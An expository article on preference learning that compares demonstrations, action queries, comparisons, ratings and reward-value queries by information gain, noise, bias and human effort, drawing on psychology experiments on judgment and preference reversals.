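# Choosing the form of a question in preference learning: answer reliability and human effort

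## The five forms of question and how they are compared

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that works out what a person wants from their answers or behaviour. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or course of behaviour by how much the person wants it. A robot with a good reward function can plan by looking for behaviour with high scores. Writing such a rule by hand is very hard for complex tasks, and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) calls learning it from people the more promising approach. The robot can ask people for this information in several forms, and an answer in one form can tell it more, or be wrong more often, than an answer in another.

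Suppose a household robot has to learn how one family likes its dinner table set. It can already find the cutlery and carry plates, but it does not know whether the family minds a crooked fork, or would rather wait five more minutes than have it carry three glasses at once.

The robot can ask for a demonstration. A person sets the table from start to finish, perhaps by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and the robot records a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and the actions the person takes in them. The person has to make every decision and carry it out.

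An action query is a smaller question. For example, a robot holding a fork stops to the right of a plate and asks which of four moves is correct. The person doesn't have to lift anything but does have to think ahead, because the best next move depends on what comes after it.

In a comparison, the robot shows two finished tables, or recordings of two attempts, and the person picks the better one. Ranking several tables is the same kind of question with more items. The person has to see which result is better but does not have to be able to set a table well.

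In a rating question, the person scores one table from 1 to 10 or gives it a thumbs up or down. They see no second table to compare it with, so they have to judge it against a standard from memory.

The last form is the reward-value query, which asks a person to put a number on an outcome. For example, if a broken glass counts as minus 100, how much is a fork on the correct side worth? A simpler version asks only whether it is worth more than 5. This form is the most direct of the five because it asks for the quantity the robot is trying to learn, but families don't measure outcomes in reward units.

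Answers in all these forms contain errors. Noise is error that varies from answer to answer and averages out over many of them, as when a tired person taps the wrong picture. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so it does not average out. Effort is the time, mental load and physical load of answering.

### Answers as choices

Comparing a guided robot arm with a score out of ten requires some common description of the two. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that much of the field now uses. They treat every answer as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends towards options with high reward. If r(c) is the reward of option c, the probability that the person picks it is

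P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β, the rationality coefficient, stands for how reliably the person's answers follow their reward function. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows very large the person always picks the best one.

If one table is better than another by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 picks the better table 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time. If the difference is only half a unit, the figure for β = 3 falls to 82%. The model therefore predicts more mistakes when the options are closer in reward, even if the person's β stays the same.

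Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential by assuming that a person settles for options that are good enough, so that the average reward of their choices falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice have that average. The exponential is the one with the highest entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty), so using it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

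What distinguishes the forms, on this account, is the set of options.

| Form | Set of options | What the reward attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every way of setting the table from the given start | The whole trajectory |
| Action query | The moves open at that moment | The move and what is likely to follow from it |
| Comparison | The two tables on show | Each table |
| Rating | The scores on the scale | The table, through a rule that links scores to rewards |
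| Reward-value query | All numbers, or "above" and "below" | The table or action, against the stated number |

The set of options is explicit in a comparison, since both tables are in view, but the robot has to guess it for a demonstration. If the person uses the everyday plates because the good ones are on a shelf they cannot reach, a robot that overlooks this will conclude that the family prefers everyday plates. The set can also be defined in more than one way. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all trajectories. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a series of action choices, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance in an unpredictable world.

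Ratings fit this scheme less well. Jeon and colleagues cover only reward and punishment. A reward stands for what the robot did, and a punishment for what the person had expected it to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the scheme to scores on a scale, but every score corresponds to the same trajectory, so the formula alone would make a 3 as likely as an 8. It needs an additional rule to link scores to rewards, such as that a person's score lies close to the true one. A threshold question fits more easily, because it amounts to comparing the table with a fixed amount of reward.

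The scheme also covers behaviour that the person didn't intend as an answer. Someone who switches the robot off halfway to the table has chosen between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it represents the trajectory so far followed by staying still, and the robot can infer that the person preferred this to whatever it was about to do. Someone who corrects a trajectory the robot has proposed is choosing among all the changes they could have made.

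Once each form has its set, the robot can combine answers from different forms, such as ten comparisons and a demonstration, in the same calculation. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies that by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

All of this assumes, as many learning methods do, that human decisions are rational apart from noise, and only experiments with people can test that assumption. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, a survey by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, cites ample psychological evidence that human decisions are not rational. People also don't always try to maximise reward when they answer. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may deliberately do the task in a less efficient way that teaches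 it more clearly.

Even within the model, we have no reason to expect the same β for every form of question. A person tends to make more mistakes when steering a robot arm through a cluttered kitchen than when pointing at a picture. Many systems still use a single value, often 1. Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for each form. The person first answers some questions according to a reward function that the robot already knows, and the robot then uses the β that makes those answers most probable.

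### How much an answer can tell

Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function after one answer, measured in bits. If eight reward functions are equally likely, the robot's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An answer that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so it supplies 1 bit. In general, the gain is the entropy before the question minus the entropy after the answer, averaged over the answers the person might give.

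An answer can supply at most log₂ n bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. A comparison has two possible answers, so it can supply at most 1 bit. A score from 1 to 10 can supply up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a choice among four actions up to 2 bits. A demonstration of ten such choices can supply up to 20 bits, enough to identify one reward function among a million. For a reward-value query, the maximum depends on how precisely the person can state the number. The threshold version has two possible answers, so its maximum is 1 bit.

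Demonstrations have a much higher ceiling than comparisons, but the ceiling is a poor guide to how much information a demonstration delivers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) calls a comparison much less informative than a demonstration because of the comparison's 1-bit limit. A demonstration would reach 20 bits only if all four actions were equally likely at every one of the ten steps, whatever had gone before, and each choice reflected only the reward function. Table-setting doesn't meet these conditions, because everyone opens the drawer, takes out a fork and walks towards the table, whatever they think about crooked forks. If nine of the ten steps are the same under every reward function still being considered, the demonstration carries at most the 2 bits of the tenth.

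The robot's uncertainty about the reward function also limits how much it can learn from an answer. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate reward functions in their simulations, so even a long demonstration could provide no more than about 10 bits of information.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adds that demonstrations are limited by their starting points. A demonstration ranks the chosen trajectory above others that begin in the same place, but it does not directly rank trajectories with different starts, such as laying a table from scratch and finishing one that is already half laid. A comparison can rank any two trajectories. The paper proves that the full set of comparisons rules out more reward functions than demonstrations of the best behaviour from every start. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of correct answers, so it does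 not show that one comparison is more informative than one demonstration.

People also demonstrate badly. Bıyık notes that a robot is hard to steer from a distance, that a person has to control many joints at once, and that human attention is limited. A crooked fork in a demonstration may reflect the family's taste or the difficulty of using the joystick.

### What noise takes away

A single comparison shows the cost of noise most simply. Suppose that the robot considers two reward functions equally likely, one that favours table A and one that favours table B. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. The person chooses, and is right 95% of the time. The robot now holds one reward function at 95% and the other at 5%, which leaves an uncertainty of

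−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so the answer has supplied about 0.71. At 80% correct the same sum gives about 0.28, and at 50% nothing at all. The loss is steeper than the error rates suggest: going from 95% to 80% correct costs more than half the information.

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but noise can also remove more of it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated the movements of simulated robots and frequently gave different ratings to trajectories of about equal merit. If a family member rating a table is equally likely to give the right score, the one above or the one below, and all ten true scores are equally common, the rating still carries about 1.8 bits, more than a perfect comparison could. This calculation overstates the information in ratings if the person never goes below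 a 7, because using only four of the ten points limits a rating to 2 bits even without noise.

The robot can reduce this problem by choosing questions with high information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty in giving it. If two tables differ only by a millimetre in the position of one spoon, the robot is entirely unsure which the person will pick, but the person is unsure too, so the gain is close to zero. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) selects comparisons using this trade-off. In simulations and a user study, this made the questions easier to answer and sped up learning.

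Noise can even reverse the order of the forms. Ghosal and colleagues computed the information gain of the best available question of each form, using the same β for all. Demonstrations were most informative when β was high, and comparisons were when β was low. They traced the reversal to uninformative options. Suppose two table layouts would each reveal a great deal about the family's taste, and dozens of bland ones would reveal little. A reliable person who can choose any layout will pick a revealing one, but an erratic person will often pick a bland one because there are so many. A comparison between the two revealing layouts excludes the bland ones. However, the robot must guess what to ask about, and if there are many things a family might care about, it may offer two layouts between which this family is indifferent. Jeon and colleagues, whose simulated people made no mistakes, found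 demonstrations best at first and comparisons best later.

All of these calculations require an estimate of how reliable the person's answers are. If the robot assumes 95% reliability when the true figure is 80%, each wrong answer shifts the odds against the true reward function by a factor of 19 instead of the correct 4. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person chooses wrongly, the probability the robot assigns to that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring towards a low β.

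### Information per unit of effort

Some answers take more effort than others, so it is natural to compare forms of question by bits per unit of effort, such as bits per second, rather than bits per answer. A person who studies two tables for ten seconds and chooses correctly 95% of the time supplies about 0.07 bits per second. A person who glances at them for four seconds and chooses correctly 80% of the time supplies about the same.

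*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this division with response times from real people. The task was to teach a program whether a word's meaning is positive or negative. A question could ask for a plain label, which is a rating with two levels, or ask the person to pick the most positive of four words and label it, or to rank all four and mark where the positive ones end. The researchers timed 83 people on picking and 63 on ranking, and fitted a simple formula to the times. They then used simulated annotators, whose answers followed human scores for each word, to count how many answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy.

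| Question | Ceiling (bits) | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the cut | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. (For ranking, the paper gives 4.3 bits, but its own formula allows 120 different answers, which gives 6.9.) Ranking yields almost seven times as much information per answer as labelling, but less than twice as much per second, and picking yields slightly more per second than ranking. With longer lists, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues predicted the highest information per second for ranking ten words. When they used different response times, as another screen layout might produce, the best question became a choice between two. Such results therefore depend on the interface as much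 as on the form of question.

Time is also an incomplete measure of effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who answered comparisons about a robot arm rated the physical demand 3.8 on average, while a separate group who guided the arm by hand rated it 31.7. Measuring time alone would not capture most of that difference. Cui and colleagues note that researchers have mostly measured the effort of teaching by duration or by questionnaires on mental load, that the questionnaire results vary hugely between people, and that the field lacks a common measure for all forms.

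*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), which deals with people who correct a computer's outlines in images, gives further reasons to be careful with ratios such as bits per click. Marks on the screen, seconds of active work and total elapsed seconds are different measures of effort, and a method can reduce one while increasing another. Even an empty answer takes time. If one form of question comes with a better editing tool, or with more computation after each answer, the gain may come from those rather than from the form, and dividing bits by clicks does not rule this out.

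### Why bias escapes the sum

Repeating a question reduces the effect of noise. If answers are right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven answers is right almost 99% of the time. A noisy form of question can therefore still be worth using if each answer takes little effort.

Repeating questions does not reduce bias, and information gain does not measure it. Suppose that the robot shows its tables through a ceiling camera, from which a crooked fork looks straight. The family cares about crooked forks but overlooks them in every comparison. Their answers are quick and consistent, and each one reduces the robot's uncertainty until it is almost certain that a fork's angle does not matter. The calculated bits per second are high throughout, because information gain measures how much the robot's uncertainty shrinks under its own model of the person. Finding out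 whether the robot is getting closer to the truth requires something to check the answers against.

Some biases do little harm. If a generous person rates every table two points too high, the order of the tables stays the same, and a robot that only has to choose the best one is unaffected. But the same bias makes the answers to a reward-value query misleading if the robot must weigh a tidy table against a broken glass. The robot can subtract the bias if its size is known, but it usually is not.

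Ghosal and colleagues tested whether adjusting β could replace that knowledge. They simulated people who think too little about the future, people who fix on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who overrate the chance of a good outcome. Fitting β to the demonstrations of the first two groups improved what the robot learned, though often not as much as knowing the exact bias did. It did not help with the third group. With the first two biases combined, the robot's loss was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with full knowledge of the bias, on a scale from 0 (as good as knowing the true reward function) to 1 (no better than acting at random).

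Their analysis also shows why a bias can distort answers to one form of question and not another. A mistaken belief about how the world works distorts a demonstration because the person relies on that belief to plan. Someone who is too confident that a tall stack of plates will stay upright will carry it recklessly when demonstrating the task. That overconfidence doesn't affect the same person's answer when they watch recordings of two completed trips and say which went better.

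## What psychology experiments show about judging, choosing and pricing

Psychologists were comparing forms of question long before robots were trained on human answers. They asked people to compare handwriting samples, assign numbers to musical tones and put prices on bets, and they recorded how often the answers were wrong or contradicted each other. Their results bear on the value of β for each form of question, which the choice model does not supply, and on the model's assumption that a person's comparisons, ratings and prices all follow one reward function.

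### How errors measure distance

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. The psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), turned this inconsistency into a method of measurement. He supposed that every look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and that the impression varies from one occasion to the next. The impressions of one sample form a bell curve around a typical value S, with standard deviation σ. The person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. For two samples, the law is

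S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. x₁₂ is the share of occasions on which the person prefers sample 1, converted into a number of these standard deviations using a table of the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 76% gives about 0.71 and 92% gives about 1.41. r is the correlation between the two impressions within a single judgment.

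In the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, every σ is the same and r is zero. With σ as the unit, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂. If someone prefers table A to table B 76% of the time, the tables are one unit apart. If they also prefer B to C 76% of the time, A and C are two units apart, and they should prefer A to C 92% of the time. Comparing A with C directly tests that prediction, so a set of comparisons can be checked for consistency. Looking back on this work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of measurement frankly subjective but valued these internal checks.

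The choice formula with β gives almost the same curve. If rewards are in units of σ and β is about 1.2, the two formulas agree to within one percentage point for any pair of tables.

The method works only if people sometimes give different answers to the same comparison. If a person prefers A to B every time, x₁₂ is infinite and the law gives no distance between them. Thurstone therefore weighted each observed share by how precisely it fixes the distance, and by his rule a 55% share counts almost nine times as much as a 99% share. A robot can rank tables using one-sided answers, but to learn whether a straight fork is worth an extra minute's wait, it needs some comparisons that the family finds hard.

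The correlation r explains part of the advantage of a comparison over two separate scores. Thurstone noted that someone in a generous mood will think better of both samples, which makes r positive and the square root smaller. For two samples one unit apart, raising r from zero to 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 76% to 84%. The mood cancels out in a comparison because it affects both samples, but if the person scores one sample on a good day and the other on a bad day, the change of mood affects the difference between the scores. r can also be negative, since a very fine sample may make the one beside it look worse. An r of −0.5 lowers the share to 72%. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for complicated things such as handwriting, and thought it was safe to assume that r is zero there.

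Thurstone applied the law to preferences in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, which he designed as a severe test of it. He wrote that the law ideally applies to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times, which hardly anyone would do for dinner tables. He instead pooled the judgments of a group in which each person judges each pair once. This works only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against some feature. If half a family loves candles and the other half hates them, the pooled comparisons come out at 50% and the law puts the tables with and without candles at the same point, although nobody is indifferent.

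### The limit on scoring one thing at a time

Someone giving a rating judges one item at a time. Psychologists study this kind of judgment with absolute identification, a task in which people hear or see a single item and name its place in a known series. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed the early experiments and expressed their results in bits.

Pollack asked listeners to identify tones by number and told them the correct number after each answer. The tones were spaced at equal ratios between 100 and 8,000 hertz. Listeners made no mistakes with sets of two or three tones, few with four, and many with five or more. Naming 14 tones without error would have supplied 3.8 bits per answer, but the information in the answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming six tones without error. Other experimenters found similar limits for other senses.

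| What people judged | Range | Items in the series | Limit (bits) | Equivalent number of items named perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 100 to 8,000 hertz | 2 to 14 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Loudness | 15 to 110 decibels | 4 to 20 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Saltiness | 0.3 to 34.7 g of salt per 100 cc of water | 3 to 17 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | The whole interval | 5 to 50 | 3.25 | 9 or 10 |

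Across all the simple qualities Miller collected, the mean was 2.6 bits and the standard deviation was 0.6. There were exceptions that Miller said he couldn't explain, such as musicians with absolute pitch who can name 50 or 60 notes.

Offering more possible answers did not increase the information people's answers carried. In one version of Hake and Garner's pointer experiment, people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other they could use only the positions in use. The limit was 3.25 bits in both. Miller concluded that the seven-point scales psychologists had long used by intuition were about right, at least for pitch.

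This evidence suggests that a family member who scores tables from 1 to 10 will supply closer to 2.6 bits than the scale's maximum of 3.3. A scale from 1 to 100 would double the maximum but probably not increase the information supplied. Even 2.6 bits may be an overestimate, because Pollack's listeners learned after every tone whether they had identified it correctly, while people who rate tables have no correct answer to aim for and get no such feedback.

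The tones in this experiment, however, differed in only one property, while tables differ in many. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a sound at once, each with five levels, and asked listeners to rate each property separately. The ratings conveyed 7.2 bits per sound, enough to identify about 150 sounds, though listeners judged each property less accurately than they would have judged it alone. A robot would probably learn more from separate scores for neatness, speed and care than from one overall score, but the person would have to give three answers.

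Miller's first suggestion for escaping the limit was to ask for relative judgments. A single comparison still supplies at most 1 bit, less than a typical rating, but it allows finer discrimination, since people can tell apart two neighbouring tones that they would confuse if they had to name them. However, comparisons require more questions. Fourteen ratings would sort 14 tones into about six groups, while putting them all in order takes at least 37 comparisons even if every answer is correct, because there are about 87 billion possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number remaining.

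### Why the previous item matters

Poor hearing does not explain these limits. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment by Lacouture and Marley in which people told the fifth and sixth items of a series apart almost perfectly when those were the only two, but did considerably worse when the same two were part of a longer series. In another experiment, spacing the tones more widely, from 363 to 652 hertz instead of 420 to 563, made almost no difference to the number of mistakes.

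Most theories assume that people compare each item with a long-term memory of how loud or high the items in the series are. Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no such memory. In their model, a person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, then adds it to the correct answer they were given for the previous item. The judged difference is slightly wrong because traces of earlier differences mix with it.

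The model predicts errors that depend on the two previous tones. Suppose the series has ten loudnesses and the last three tones are numbers 4, 8 and 6. The true step from 8 to 6 is −2, and the step before it was +4. If a tenth of the earlier step leaks into this one (an illustrative figure), the person perceives a step of −1.6 and places the tone at 6.4. The answer has moved towards 8, the previous tone, and away from 4, the one before that.

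Experiments show that judgments move both towards and away from earlier items. In a study by Ward and Lockhead, listeners who numbered tones by loudness answered too low after a softer tone and too high after a louder one. Tones further back had the opposite effect, which was weaker and faded with distance. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong order effects. Ward and Lockhead found the pull towards the previous item even when they played no tones. People guessed a number and were then told the "correct" one, and their next guess leaned towards it.

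The explanation is less certain than the pattern. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) accepted that the model predicts most of the classic effects, but objected that it does not predict how long people take to answer. They had also found that people answer more accurately after a large jump from one item to the next, and argued that the model could fit this only if it no longer fitted other effects. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the greater accuracy when fitted to the individual answers, but conceded that it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the model.

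Order effects matter to anyone who collects ratings, whatever causes them. When items appear in random order, the effects raise some scores and lower others, so they act as noise. But a robot that asks for ratings while it learns will often show attempts that get steadily better. If each score is pulled towards the previous attempt, the ratings will lag behind the improvement, and collecting more ratings in the same order will repeat the error. Comparisons are not entirely free of this bias, since Stewart and colleagues cite the same pull towards earlier items in judgments of relative intensity.

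### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Noise and order effects are compatible with a stable preference that people report imperfectly. Experiments on bets raised the possibility that the preference itself depends on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs such as this one:

- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
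- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet pays an average of 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 per game, and the long shot pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. People may reasonably prefer either. But if each bet has some value to a person, they should choose the one they value more and also give it the higher price.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Seventy-three per cent of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

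In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, people named the highest price they would pay for a bet. In the third, 14 students received long individual instructions and then played the bets for real winnings of up to $8. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel determined an offer for each bet. If the offer matched or exceeded the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the student played it. Under this rule, a student's best strategy is to state what the bet is truly worth to them, because asking for more risks missing a good offer and asking for less risks selling for too little.

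| Experiment | People | Price | Stakes | Safe-bet choices where the long shot got the higher price | Long-shot choices where the safe bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how consistent the contradiction can be. One student in the third experiment chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the safe bet at 400 each time. On average the long shot was worth 385 points and the safe bet 386. His prices for the long shot varied, but even the lowest was well above his price for the safe bet. The most the safe bet could pay was 400 points, so he had made no deduction for the chance of losing.

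Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips of attention could produce these results. In their model, each person has a true preference and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. They solved for p, the share of true preferences that favour the safe bet. Fitting the data required p × (1 − p) to be between about 0.27 and 0.32, but it cannot exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, the model predicts equal numbers of reversals in the two directions. In the first experiment, however, 42.5% of all answers were reversals towards a higher price for the long shot and 3.1% were reversals the other way.

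On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, and the average was just as high when they went on to contradict themselves. These ratings suggest that they weren't choosing almost at random between two equally good bets, which would also have produced similar totals.

The second experiment gives stronger evidence because its 49 pairs of bets varied in how much a person could win and lose. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. Random choices would not vary with the losses in this way. The difference in losses had no such effect on the prices, which varied with the winnings instead. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this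 ratio had no relation to their choices (−0.03).

### How the form of answer changes what counts

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the difference by how people work out an answer. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start with the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risks. Because probabilities are hard to convert into dollars, the reduction tends to be too small. This hardly matters for a bet that wins 99% of the time, but it leaves the price of a long shot much too high. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth for long shots and 7 cents below for safe bets. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the two chances of winning directly, then the two losses.

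One student defended his price for a long-shot bet by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much less than half, he replied that he had considered the odds when choosing, but had looked at the relative size of the payoffs when naming a price.

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic gave a more general account in 1988. They compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. For example, a person might state the price at which a better, more expensive product would be as attractive as a cheaper one. If the answers came from fixed values, people would then choose according to the trade-off they had just stated. They found instead that the attribute people regard as most important counts for more in choices than in matching. Choosing the option that is better on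 that attribute is easy to do and justify, while filling in a number requires a person to weigh one attribute against another.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, asked people for their preferences between options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option, and least often when they matched options or stated a value in money. Ratings fell in between. People can therefore weight the same features of a table differently depending on whether they are asked for a comparison, a rating or a reward value.

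### Side by side or one at a time

In the experiments on bets, people chose between bets they saw together and priced bets they saw alone, so the question and the presentation both changed. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, separated the two by asking for a price in every condition. He told 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50.

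| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B. Among students who saw only one, those with A offered more than those with B. The second difference was weak on its own, but the change between the two conditions was far larger than chance would explain.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is a defect. When students see one dictionary alone, they price it mostly by its cover. When they see both together, they can also judge the number of entries.

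*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many results of this kind, including one that is clearer than the dictionary example. Students set salaries for two programmers, one with a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 who had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and one with an average of 3.0 who had written 70. When students saw both programmers together, they gave the more experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. When they saw only one, they gave the more experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

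Hsee and colleagues told 294 students about an applicant who had taken an invented exam and asked them to rate her potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one of four exam scores. The average ratings depended heavily on what the students knew about the exam.

| What students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
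| The average was 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without a reference point, people rated the worst possible applicant and the best possible one almost alike. When they knew only the average, their ratings mainly separated applicants above it from applicants below it. When they knew the range, their ratings separated all four applicants. Giving the range also removed a reversal in prices. Hsee asked people about two CD players, one that held more discs and one with better sound, and described the sound quality with a distortion figure that few people understand. People who saw one player alone offered $256 for the larger and $212 for the better-sounding one, but people who saw both preferred the better-sounding one. When Hsee gave the range of distortion figures on the market, people who saw one player alone also offered more for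 the better sound, $222 against $177. Anyone who asks for ratings can provide a similar reference with little effort by showing the worst and best tables first.

Judging items separately is sometimes clearly worse than comparing them. Hsee (1998) found that when people judged dinner sets separately, they rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one, which is the better set because it has seven more usable pieces.

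But a side-by-side view does not always correct a mistake. In the experiment that first showed the effect, people judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the second higher. A person may well care about both money and equal treatment, so neither answer is obviously wrong. A comparison may also draw attention to a difference that would never bother the family in daily life, because they would use only one of the tables.

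Ratings in practice often fall between these conditions. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who judges options one after another will remember the earlier ones and compare. A family member's fortieth rating is therefore partly a comparison with the earlier tables they remember.

### What makes reversals rarer

Real money and practice do not eliminate preference reversals. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic, 11 of 14 students made at least one reversal of the predicted kind despite careful instructions, repetition and real winnings. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear when they repeated the work in 1979 under controls that economists would accept, but it persisted when people played for money. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* studied gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, who could draw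 on their own experience. These gamblers also used different strategies for choosing and pricing, and contradicted themselves both on bets that favoured them and on bets that did not.

The wording of the price question made more difference. Asking what people would pay instead of what they would sell for brought long-shot prices down close to the bets' average worth, and reversals fell from 83% to 51% of safe-bet choices. The two experiments used different bets and students, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Part of the original effect may also come from the difference between seeing bets together and seeing them separately. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports two experiments in which choices and prices agreed when the viewing conditions matched. People preferred the riskier bets on both measures when they judged each bet separately, and the less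 risky ones on both when they judged the bets together.

Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a series of trades that exposes the inconsistency and makes the person lose points. The experimenter sells the person the long shot at the person's own price, swaps it for the safe bet that the person prefers, and buys the safe bet back at the person's lower price. At the last prices given by the student in the transcript, he would lose 550 − 400 = 150 points each round and end up with no bet. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood this scheme. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers expressed their feelings.

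These interviews do not settle the long dispute over whether people have stable preferences underlying their answers. On one view they do, and reversals are errors that people correct once they notice them, as the nine who revised their answers may have done. On the opposing view, people construct a preference when asked, using whatever method suits the question, and have nothing more definite to report beforehand. The nine revisions could also fit this view, because the experimenter pressed the students harder the longer they held out, and a person who changes an answer to be consistent may be settling on a preference for the first time. Some economists take a middle position and treat preferences as probabilistic, varying from moment to moment around something stable.

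Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that anyone who infers a person's values from choices or prices should expect the result to change with the form of answer. They did not regard the reversals as proof of irrationality. A shortcut such as starting from the prize saves mental effort, and it may do little harm if nobody arranges bets to exploit it.

A robot that combines comparisons and prices in one calculation has the same problem. Fitting a separate β to each form of question, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, allows prices to be noisier than choices. It cannot account for the results from the 49 pairs of bets, where losses affected choices but hardly affected prices, and prizes affected prices but not choices. To fit both sets of answers, the robot would need different weights for each form of question, and it would then have to decide which weights to use when it sets the table.

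## Scoring against comparing in seven crowdsourced tasks

Tasks with known answers can show whether people answer more accurately when they choose or when they name a number. Preference reversals cannot show this, because bets have no correct price. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave online workers seven tasks, asked some for numbers and others to compare pairs, and counted each group's mistakes. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published revised figures and a fuller theory.

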